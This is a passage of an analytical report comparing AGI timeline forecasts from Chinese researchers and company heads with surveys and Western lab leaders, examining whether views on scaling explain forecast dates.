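| Machines can do AI research | 109.0 | 123.6 |
| Machines can do every job | 104.2 | 168.6 |

Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates in every row, but the gap ranges from about five months to 64 years. As in the 2023 survey, the answers about tasks and jobs conflict. Respondents from Asia gave 30 years for every task but 109 years for AI research alone. The 28-year figure for China may also depend heavily on the question's wording, so it is better evidence that these researchers were relatively optimistic than that they expected HLMI in 2044.

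### Did the difference last?

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar survey, mostly in late 2019, and used 296 researchers' forecasts. Researchers who had studied in Asia put human-level AI 49 percent fewer years away than those who had studied in North America. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this result to add that it does not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. They tested many possible explanations for differences in the forecasts, and the more explanations are tested, the more likely it is that some will look important by chance.

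The 49 percent figure also seems too large. The regression used the logarithm of the number of years, so the coefficient for Asia, −0.472, multiplies the number of years by e^−0.472, or about 0.62. That makes the wait 38 percent shorter. The 49 percent figure appears to come from reading a coefficient directly as a percentage.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the 2016 question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds that the difference between Asia and North America was statistically significant in all three surveys.

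The 44-year and 11-year gaps are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the gap shrank. The first is between Asia and North America alone, while the second is between Asia and all other regions, including Europe, where researchers gave earlier dates than North Americans in 2016. The 2023 survey is the stronger evidence that a gap exists, since 1,714 people answered its HLMI question. People in Asia were slightly less likely to reply than others, so the survey's overall date may be a little too late.

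### How could the surveys give opposite results?

Zeng and Sun's data don't show that people in China expect strong AI later than foreign experts do, but a corrected comparison might. That result could be consistent with the international surveys.

The international surveys covered authors at selective conferences, wherever they lived, while most of Zeng and Sun's respondents were from outside AI research. That difference alone might be expected to make the Chinese dates earlier. When Walsh asked 548 readers of a news website his question, their median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2039, more than twenty years before the experts'. On the other hand, Chinese researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences may be more optimistic than colleagues in China who work on other kinds of AI.

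The surveys also asked about different things:

| Survey | What has to arrive |
|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | AI that equals people in all aspects of intelligence, or surpasses them |
| Walsh, 2017 | A computer that does most professions as well as a typical person |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machines that do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker |
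| Grace and colleagues, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

Walsh's standard is the easiest to meet, so people with identical views should give earlier dates under it than under Zeng and Sun's. Grace and colleagues' definition is at least as demanding as Zeng and Sun's on ability, and it adds a condition about cost. It would produce earlier dates only if respondents in China read something extra into "all aspects of intelligence", as those who mentioned consciousness evidently did.

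"Strong AI" also covers two events. A respondent who expected human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence after 2120 could have honestly chosen either date.

Small changes in wording can move dates by more than a decade. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year gap between Asia and everywhere else. Zeng and Sun asked for a date without specifying a probability, so it is impossible to tell which of these two wordings their question resembles.

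### Is there anything more recent?

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues still take their expert date for HLMI from the 2023 survey. They also cite a 2025 expert panel's forecasts of AI's effects on society by 2040 and of progress in mathematics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covers a 2025 survey of 475 people about the route to AGI.

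In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. They asked whether AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, but not when. Fifty percent agreed that it will, and about 33 percent disagreed. Tsinghua students were more doubtful than Peking students, although they also said they knew more about AI. Corvino and Li note that public survey data on what people in China think about AI are rare.

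The old dates may differ greatly from what Chinese researchers expect now. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Zeng and Sun collected their answers before that shift, when, they note, far fewer people were discussing AGI.

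## Do the dates follow from views about scaling?

The dates in the Chinese forecasts are only loosely related to whether the forecasters think scaling today's models will lead to AGI. The early dates come from people who seem fairly satisfied with today's methods, and the dates in the 2040s come from people who think something is missing.

However, most of the researchers who rely on scaling have given no date. The pattern therefore depends on a few people, and differences in how they define AGI could explain it just as well.

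### Why a view about scaling might set the date

If researchers already know how to build AGI, the date depends on resources. Suppose AGI takes 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest training runs. If the available computing power grows tenfold a year, developers will have enough in three years. If it grows threefold a year, they will need about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3). Li Guangmi, who moderated a panel at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, said that each leading model company's computing power grows about tenfold a year, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

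Forecasts of this kind can be roughly right even if their estimate of the computing power needed is far off. If AGI turned out to need 10,000 times as much computing power instead of 1,000, it would arrive only one year later, assuming computing power grows tenfold each year.

The date of a missing discovery is much harder to predict. Suppose researchers have a 10 percent chance of making it in any given year. Their chance of having made it after n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50 percent in year 7 but doesn't reach 90 percent until year 22. With a 30 percent chance each year, it passes 50 percent in year 2 and 90 percent in year 7. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, and buying more chips may hardly change it.

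The mechanism supports only part of the hypothesis. People who think they know how to build AGI should be able to give a date, although it could be late if chips are scarce. People who think AGI still requires a discovery should give a wide range of dates or decline to answer, but they needn't expect a long wait, because the discovery could come next year.

### What the AGI-Next speakers said about the route

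Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the summit two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that several executives there said chatbots were nearing their limits and the industry should turn to agents. They disagreed more about how much today's methods can still achieve.

Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was the most satisfied with existing methods, at least for business products. He saw no sign of progress slowing there and little need for radical innovation. Developers keep making models larger and then training them carefully on real tasks.

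Yao also thought that self-learning had already begun. He said that Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project, and that the coding company Cursor retrains its models every few hours on what users do. He expected gradual change rather than a leap. He thought there was no agreed test for self-learning. If a company announced a self-learning model in 2027, he asked, would people believe it because the model made money as a trader, or because it solved an old scientific problem?

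His examples don't show whether self-learning can lead to AGI. A model that writes the software around itself improves the product, but it still has the same abilities until someone trains a new version. Yao also said that researchers in China don't know how to achieve continual learning, or even whether it is possible.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot talked about getting more out of scaling, a plan that doesn't depend on any future discovery. He wanted to improve token efficiency (how much a model learns from each piece of text) and the length of text a model can work with at once. His team had doubled token efficiency with a different training algorithm, so a model needed half as much text to learn the same amount. A new design also ran six to ten times as fast as the usual one.

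Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) was still at an early stage because nobody had put enough computing power behind it. He believed developers could build general agents if they kept improving models' abilities, for example through scaling. He expected self-learning to be the next big method and thought models' memory would take at least another year to feel human.

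Liang puts continual learning before AI that develops its own successor, but Lin disagrees. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin says that automated AI researchers might not need much self-learning, because training a model may become a standard procedure. He could be right about running a known procedure, but finding a better one takes research, which is much harder for a researcher that can't remember its failed experiments.

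Tang Jie of Zhipu was more doubtful about scaling. He said it still works and Zhipu would keep doing it, but he called it the dumbest way to make models more intelligent. Increasing training data from 10 to 30 terabytes, and then perhaps to 100, brings gains, but a company might spend one or two billion for very little improvement. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of investment. For example, with invented numbers, a project that costs 1 billion and adds 10 points to a test score is more efficient than one that costs 2 billion and adds 12, although the second produces the better model.

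Tang expected this pressure to produce a new paradigm, perhaps in continual learning, memory or the handling of images and sound. He said it "will definitely emerge" in 2026. So someone can think a discovery is missing and still expect it soon.

Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was the most interested in what large models can't do. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that models can't prove their own correctness and may never entirely stop making things up. He also warned that errors compound when agents work in a chain. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

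This is a problem for reliability, but it doesn't rule out AGI. People can't prove their own correctness either, but they complete long projects by noticing and fixing their mistakes. Yang Qiang expected large general models to work alongside small specialised ones that hold private local data, which could happen with or without AGI.

Zhang Bo, an academician at Tsinghua who gave the closing speech, divided future AI into three levels. He said that AI that can act already exists, that AI that can bear responsibility doesn't and would be technically very difficult, and that conscious AI is what people fear most. He didn't discuss scaling or give a route or a date, so his speech can't be used to test whether dates follow from views about scaling.

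None of the six gave a date for AGI at the summit. That may be partly because the panel's topics were company strategy, the next paradigm, agents and China's chances of leading the field.

### How Tang Jie's argument changed during 2026

By July, Tang was much less sure that AGI needed a new paradigm. In a letter to his staff, he wrote that memory, continual learning and self-judgement (a model's ability to assess its own work) had once seemed to require one, but that these problems were gradually disappearing. The full letter appears in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信：“GLM时刻”之后，什么是更重要的事* (2026).

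Tang argued that a model that has a long context and can search stored documents has something close to memory. He thought that releasing new models more often comes close to continual learning, and that the best models were beginning to judge their own work.

Frequent releases are a poor substitute for the learning Liang has in mind. Even monthly releases wouldn't include information about Xiao Wang, the colleague in Liang's example, because it isn't in the general training data. A model could look it up in a stored note, but only if it had already identified the fact as worth recording. The two founders therefore seem to disagree about whether the most important piece is still missing.

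Tang also defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence rather than the intelligence of one genius, and says it should be able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. By most definitions, that is closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

Elsewhere in the same letter, he uses a lower bar for AGI, roughly the ability of one person. There he cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, for the argument that more computing power could produce superintelligence even if no single model ever exceeds human level. If the number of AGI copies the world can run grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100 million after five years, which implies a starting number of 1,000. This argument relies more purely on scaling than any other in the letter, but it applies only after someone has built AGI.

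In a post on 17 September, Tang described what self-improvement looks like in practice. Within two weeks, GLM-5.3-Flash had roughly tripled the throughput (the amount of work handled in a given time) of the system that runs it, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Yicai puts the gain at 3.2 times and says an agent based on GLM-5.3 did most of the work. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips.

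Tang said the main lesson was about feedback. Agents got stuck because they didn't know why something had become worse, and rarely because they couldn't write the code. An agent couldn't locate the fault from a result like "Throughput fell 20 percent", and a full test took hours, so his team gave the agent quick, lightweight checks that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions.

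In one case, the agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages to its cause. The fix cut data-movement overhead from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent. If those are shares of the running time, the fix made the process about 1.4 times as fast. The agent can't repeat that gain because less than 1 percent is left to save, so self-improvement can continue only if agents keep finding new things to improve.

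A faster system also doesn't make the model more intelligent, although it frees up chips for research and training. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists". People still set the goals, build the feedback and review every risky change.

His more ambitious claim is that every task an agent completes can become a training exercise for its successor. Zhipu calls this "fully self-training". The next GLM model would train in environments that the previous one built, on data that models generated and checked, using infrastructure that models helped optimise. The definition comes from a September fundraising announcement, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes in detail.

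Zhipu expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion after costs. 凤凰网 says 60 percent of this was for recursive self-improvement, but that share also covers the next base model and computing power in general. The company plans to spend all the money by 30 June 2028, which is again a budget deadline, not a date for AGI.

Others doubt that the loop achieves much yet. Qu Ao, a researcher from MIT who used to work in ByteDance's Seed team, thinks only partial loops work today. In 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), Qu traces the recent progress to agents that can read code, change it, run it and carry on from the result for a long time. The article still calls recursive self-improvement a gimmick for now. Tang and Qu both say full recursive self-improvement is far off. They differ mostly on how much one can infer about a large loop from a small one.

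Others besides Zhipu are interested in this route. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). In November, Tang warned that self-improvement also creates new risks for human oversight, as Levi Li reported.

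Tang is a useful test of the hypothesis because he changed his view of the route to AGI within a year. In January he was waiting for a new paradigm, and by July he thought that much of the remaining work was engineering. If his date followed from his view of the route, he should have become more willing to give one, or given an earlier one, but he gave no date for AGI on either occasion.

### Routes and dates side by side

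The table includes everyone discussed so far who has a stated or fairly clear view of the route to AGI. "Loosely" means the person's view of scaling has to be inferred. "No" means the person relies heavily on existing methods, and so ought to be able to give a date, but hasn't given a current one. "Untestable" means the person favours another route, or an uncertain one, and gives no date.

| Forecaster | Route to AGI | Implied year or bound | What counts as AGI | Fits? |
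|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Predicting the next token in all kinds of data | Already, on a loose definition | More capable than many people | Yes |
| Zhou Hongyi | Learning common sense from video | 2025 | Not stated | Loosely |
| Luo Fuli | Agents that speed up research | By 2028 | Not stated | Loosely |
| Zhang Peng | Better algorithms, then whatever bottleneck comes next | Probably not by 2030 | Human-like behaviour, for example average ability in many areas | Loosely |
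| Robin Li, in 2024 | Nobody knows it | Not before 2034 (since withdrawn) | As smart as a person | Yes |
| Chen Deli | Continual learning | 2035 to 2045 | Stable general intelligence across domains | Yes |
| The 2049 report | Self-evolution, which needs a body | Between 2035 and 2049, with prototypes in 2030 | Must include self-evolution | Partly |
| Zhang Yaqin | A new model design, then robots and biology | 2040 to 2045 | Better than over 95% of people at over 95% of tasks | Partly |
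| Liang Wenfeng | Scaling, continual learning, then self-improvement | None in 2026 | Everything people can do, physical work aside | No |
| Tang Jie | Long tasks, teams of agents, self-training | None | The sum of all human intelligence | No |
| Yang Zhilin | More efficient scaling, AI-led research | None | Not stated | No |
| Lin Junyang | Scaling, self-learning, then the physical world | None | Solves rare problems that nobody else can | No |
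| Yao Shunyu | Larger models, real tasks, gradual self-learning | None | Not stated | No |
| Yang Qiang | Large models working with specialised ones | None | Not stated | Untestable |
| Song-Chun Zhu | Agents with their own values | None | Finds its own tasks and acts on its own values | Untestable |
| Dai Qionghai | Copying the brain, or new kinds of chip | None | Not stated | Untestable |
| Mu-ming Poo | Merging language models with brain-based AI | None for AGI | Not stated | Untestable |
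| Wang Xingxing | Perhaps a general model for robots | None for AGI | Not stated | Untestable |

Only eight of the eighteen rows have a year or a bound. Huang, Zhou and Luo give the three earliest dates, and all three seem to think that existing methods will get most of the way to AGI. The other five think that something important is missing. The hypothesis predicts this pattern.

Two of the later forecasts fit less well. The 2049 report rejects a purely digital route but forecasts AGI prototypes in 2030, earlier than Chen or Zhang Yaqin expects AGI. The date can be this early because the prototypes don't need self-evolution.

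Zhang Yaqin expects a new model design by 2029, but he puts AGI later mostly because he thinks it also requires robots and links to living things. So he would probably still give a date well after 2029 even if someone convinced him that the Transformer was good enough.

Liang doesn't fit the hypothesis because it treats trust in scaling and belief in a missing discovery as opposites, and he holds both views. His refusal to give a date makes sense under the mechanism, since a roadmap with one unscheduled step has no end date, even if the other steps are predictable.

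The hypothesis explains less easily why Yang Zhilin and Yao give no date. Neither has named a discovery that AGI must wait for, so they should find it easier than Liang to estimate a year. But someone can trust scaling without knowing how much computing power AGI will need. In the invented example above, a forecaster who can't tell whether AGI needs 1,000 or a billion times today's computing power is left with a range of three to nine years even if computing power grows tenfold a year, and six to nineteen years if it grows threefold.

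### Which comes first, self-improvement or robots?

Much of the disagreement is about the order of events. Liang puts robots last, after AI that can develop its own successor. Tang gave a similar order in January. He said AI must first complete long tasks inside phones and computers, which would let it do a whole job, and "only then" could it enter the physical world. Lin also expected rapid progress on computer tasks in 2026, and expected the combination of agents and robots to become important over the following three to five years.

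The 2049 report argues that self-evolution needs a body. Zhang Yaqin also expects a decade of progress in robotics before AGI, and Wang Xingxing has suggested that a robot model might itself be AGI. Zhu wants an agent that learns by living in its surroundings, which matter more to him than having a physical robot. His own example, Tong Tong, lives in a simulated world.

Whether someone puts robots before or after AGI affects their date for AGI, because robots improve slowly and only those who put robots first have to allow time for that.

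Some of the disagreement about order comes only from how people define AGI. Two people who expect the same events in the same years will give different dates for AGI if only one of them requires it to have physical skills. Zhang Yaqin's disagreement with Liang may be largely about definitions.

The 2049 report's contributors make a causal claim that self-evolution needs a body. This is easier to test, because if it's true, an AI without a body shouldn't be able to keep improving itself. Zhipu's agent improved its own infrastructure without a robot, by reading code and measuring the results. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because people still directed the work and the agent improved the infrastructure around the model, not the model's abilities. A digital system that developed several better successors by itself would be strong evidence against it.

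Lin's view suggests a compromise. He pointed out that despite impressive results such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, AI has not yet transformed drug development because someone still has to run physical experiments. He wants AI to direct robots that run them. By this reasoning, AI could learn to improve software without a body but would need laboratories to make discoveries in chemistry or medicine. How much the need for robots delays AGI then depends on whether AGI has to make such discoveries.

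### Could something else explain the pattern?

Occupation explains very little of the difference between the dates. The dated forecasts from companies run from 2025 to 2045 and those from scientists run from "already" to 2049, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

Age doesn't explain the dates much better. Zhou Hongyi and Robin Li are both in their fifties and run technology companies they founded. Within a few months of each other in 2024, Zhou reportedly expected AGI in a year and Li said it was more than ten years away. Lin and Yao, both born in the 1990s, gave no date.

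The definition of AGI is a much stronger rival explanation for the dates. Huang, who says AGI exists to some extent, has the loosest definition in the table. Zhang Yaqin has one of the strictest definitions and one of the latest dates. Zhang Peng is one exception, because he is willing to consider average human ability as a standard but still doubts that AI will reach it by 2030. Even so, a sceptic about scaling could argue that definitions explain most of the dates in the table, with easier definitions producing earlier dates.

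Definitions and routes are also hard to separate because people tend to define AGI by what they think current AI lacks. Zhu thinks AI needs its own values and includes them in his definition. The 2049 report's contributors do the same with self-evolution. Anyone who defines AGI this way will conclude that today's methods are insufficient, so the link between route and date comes partly from how they define AGI.

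When a forecast was made also matters. Huang and Luo, who predict the two earliest dates for AGI among the forecasts still worth considering, had seen the models of 2026. The five forecasts that predict later dates were all made in 2024 or 2025.

Access to computing power might influence which route people prefer. Lin said that American companies may have ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones, and that serving customers used up most of what his team had. Companies short of computing power have good reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

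Tang's change of emphasis fits this explanation. He called scaling the dumbest way forward just after Zhipu had raised about HK$4.9 billion from its stock market listing. He wrote the July letter, proposing to turn computing power into "fuel for evolution", two days after Zhipu placed shares worth more than six times as much. But models had also improved a lot in those six months, and that alone could have changed his mind. Liang is a counterexample, because he still believes in scaling even though DeepSeek is short of chips.

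It is less clear why a chip shortage would change someone's date. A Chinese founder's own supply matters a lot to when their company will build AGI, but hardly at all to when anyone in the world will. If computing power grows tenfold a year, a company with a hundredth of its rival's is two years behind, and at threefold growth it is about four. Forecasters seldom say whether they mean the date for their own company or for the world.

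### How much can eighteen cases show?

Of the eight forecasters who gave a year or a bound, the three who seem satisfied with existing methods gave the three earliest dates. If dates were unrelated to views on methods, this would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, since there are 56 ways to choose three people from eight.

But that calculation assumes someone classified each person's route without knowing their date, which isn't true here. Zhou was reacting to a video model and Luo was describing her team's productivity, and neither clearly said scaling is enough. Without those two, Huang is the only one of the remaining six who thinks the field has already found the method. The chance that he would have the earliest date by luck is one in six.

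Huang's answer of "already" also applies only to a loose definition, and he gives no year for a stricter one. If he is left out for that reason, everyone who remains thinks something is missing, so there is nobody to compare them with and the hypothesis can't be tested.

The sample also isn't random, because it consists of people whom journalists chose to interview or organisers invited to speak. Several of the views on the route to AGI come from a summit that Tang convened. Researchers who hold the same opinions but have no famous employer don't appear. Surprising dates are also more likely to make the news, so the dated forecasts may be more extreme than most views in the field.

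Individual cases can still disprove simple rules linking views about scaling to dates. Tang thinks a breakthrough is missing but expects it within a year. Liang trusts scaling but gives no date, and Zhang Yaqin's late date has more to do with robots and biology than with scaling.

A better test would be to give many researchers the same definition of AGI and ask how likely it is that today's methods are enough to reach it, when they expect it if those methods are enough, and when they expect it if they aren't. If the two dates were far apart, views about scaling would matter a great deal. If they were close, such as 2034 and 2036 for a typical researcher, disagreements about when AGI will arrive would have to come from something else.

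## How do the forecasts compare with those of Western lab leaders?

By late 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described AGI as already here or at most about three years away. No head of a Chinese AI company currently gives a date for it. Academics' views are much harder to sort by country, because both China and the West have some who think AGI is close and others who think the field is taking the wrong approach. Most of the difference between Chinese and Western forecasts is therefore between company heads, and much of it exists because Western heads are more willing to name a year.

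Comparing forecasts from different years makes the gap between Chinese and Western lab leaders look larger than it is. Chen Deli of DeepSeek gave a forecast of ten to twenty years in November 2025. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was two to three years away, which puts the midpoints of the two forecasts more than eleven years apart. But *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese round-up of AGI forecasts, reports that Hassabis was still saying five to ten years until early 2026. The midpoints were therefore seven and a half years apart when Chen spoke, and about four of the eleven years come from Hassabis later shortening his forecast.

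### May 2024: Robin Li, Elon Musk and Sam Altman

Li told his Paris audience that AGI was more than ten years away. NBC Bay Area reported his remark alongside two American forecasts. Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, had said that AGI would probably be available by 2026, and Altman had said in January that it could come in the "reasonably close-ish future".

Li and Musk clearly disagreed. Li's earliest date, May 2034, is more than seven years after Musk's date of the end of 2026. Li's definition can't explain the gap, because AI "as smart as" a person is a fairly low standard and should have led him to an early date. Altman sounded very different from Li but didn't strictly contradict him, because he gave no year.

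Li also said that American and European companies focus on building the most powerful model, while Chinese companies focus on applications. He complained that no product built around AI had yet reached 100 million daily users in any country. Progress in 2024 could easily seem slower to someone who judged it by products than to someone who judged it by what the best models could do.

### September 2025: Zhang Peng and Altman

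The two men in the second pair make largely compatible statements, though one sounds like a believer and the other like a doubter. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". He added that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, though AI might still fail at some things that people find easy.

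Reuters, apparently referring to the same interview, wrote that Altman had predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, and quoted Zhang, who expected AI in 2030 to surpass people in one or several respects but fall far short in many. A model that outperforms everyone at some tasks but fails at others that anyone can do would fit both predictions, so they disagreed mainly about whether such a model should be called superintelligence.

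Reuters also mentioned Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, who had speculated in 2024 that superintelligence could exist by 2035. So company heads outside China didn't agree on a date either.

### What Western leaders say in 2026

| Speaker | Date of statement | Forecast | What has to arrive | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | "Welcome to the AGI era" | AGI, a "gray, fuzzy thing" | 2026 |
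| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 6 December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | Not stated | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Reported October 2026 | AGI turning point in 2026 to 2027 | In 2025, AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 to 2027 |
| Elon Musk | Reported October 2026 | This year or next | AI that surpasses the smartest people | 2026 to 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Two to three years | Every human cognitive ability | 2028 to 2029 |

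The entries for Amodei and Musk come from 程, who paraphrases both men in Chinese, so their exact words are uncertain. 程 does not say when or where Amodei spoke.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was more guarded than the slogan. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

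Three days later, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive said the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. If OpenAI is already in the AGI era with a fifth of the work left, the era must have begun before AGI was achieved. Brockman's remark is therefore weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI thinks AI now matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

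Altman has been more specific about research. In October 2025 he set OpenAI the goal of building an AI research intern, and the harder goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said on 29 September that OpenAI had reached the first goal. The second is his closest thing to a dated forecast of recursive self-improvement, though it is a company target rather than a prediction.

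In December, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He expected AI to make discoveries that people once thought impossible, such as nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. But he said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people could do such things. This is vaguer about timing than what he said about 2030 a year earlier.

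### Amodei's "powerful AI"

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he considers imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, and can run as millions of copies. It needs no body, although it can control robots and laboratory equipment. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

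At Davos in January 2025, Amodei gave January 2028 as the latest date for AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" (quoted in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*). That standard is much like Zhang Yaqin's, but two months later Zhang put AGI at 2040 to 2045. Zhang's roadmap also includes robots and brain–computer interfaces, which Amodei's "powerful AI" does not require, so the two men may be closer on intellectual tasks than their dates suggest.

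### Did Hassabis resign?

Hassabis still makes his forecasts from inside Google, although ChinaTalk wrote that he resigned from the company on 5 August 2026. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, and Hassabis now works on AGI strategy and the scientific uses of AI.

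Most of his 2026 forecasts appear in The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), which still calls him chief executive:

| Date | His position | What he said | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Chief executive | AGI very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Chief executive | Three to five years, with an error of at most one year | 2029 to 2031 |
| August 2026 | Becoming chairman | Close at hand | None |
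| October 2026 | Chairman | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

Between June and October, the midpoint moved about fourteen months earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. What he forecast at the start of the year is less certain. 程 reports that he had shortened his estimate to three to five years by then, while Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer estimates from him at Davos and at a February summit in India.

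Hassabis also sets a high standard. He requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for original thought that almost no human would pass. In Kanchwala's version, an AI that knows only what people knew by 1911 has to work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In 程's version, an AI with only pre-1901 knowledge has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

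The Paper links Demis Hassabis's shorter forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs fit proteins in the hardest cases. However, a specialised system could improve enormously at this task without getting any closer to reinventing relativity.

### Chinese and Western statements from 2026

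In about April 2026, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi said AGI could arrive within two years, while Hassabis thought it very likely within five. Her date was earlier, but he expressed much more confidence, so they could both have held the same view. She also leads a model team rather than a company. Even so, their forecasts show that people in Chinese AI companies don't always expect AGI later than Western lab leaders do.

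Liang Wenfeng and Hassabis differ mainly on whether anyone can predict when a discovery will be made. Liang told his investors in May, between Hassabis's April and June forecasts, that nobody had a working method for continual learning, and he gave no year. In June, Hassabis gave a range and a margin of error.

By autumn, OpenAI and Zhipu were both describing the first steps of recursive self-improvement. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which summarises Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), says OpenAI's system could do a junior AI researcher's work for a week. Tang Jie said in September that an agent had sped up the software behind Zhipu's models, though his company was still far from full recursive self-improvement.

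Altman and Tang differ more in tone than in results. Altman went on to speak of a singularity, while Tang wrote about quick checks and faulty code. Both worried about control. Altman said he wasn't very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on how far and fast it goes. Tang warned in November of new risks to human oversight.

### How timelines shortened in autumn 2026

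Hassabis was one of many people who brought their dates forward that autumn. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

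They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation was 2040, the middle of Chen Deli's range. Full automation may be a much harder standard than outperforming experts, so 2040 shouldn't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's 2027.

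A year earlier, some forecasts had been getting later. Between February 2025 and February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus moved the year by which AGI had an even chance of arriving from 2031 to 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Chen and Zhang Peng gave their cautious answers during that period. No comparable Chinese statements show whether they have since changed their minds, as Hassabis did.

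### Academics and company heads

In the West, forecasts vary greatly with occupation. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and writes about AI risk, found that leaders of AI companies expected AGI in two to five years. The published researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. The survey's earlier date and demanding definition of AGI probably account for several years of the difference, but hardly all of it.

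The researchers came from around the world, so that comparison doesn't separate nationalities neatly. But it does show why it's a mistake to compare an American chief executive's forecast with a Chinese professor's and attribute the difference to their countries.

Western academics disagree with each other as much as Chinese ones do. 程 collected three views in October 2026:

- Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, thinks superintelligence may take another five to ten years, which implies 2031 to 2036.
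- Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford, doesn't know when AGI will arrive. He says that today's benchmarks certainly can't show whether it has.
- Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, says that in the best case there is hope of proving within five years that the field is on the right path.

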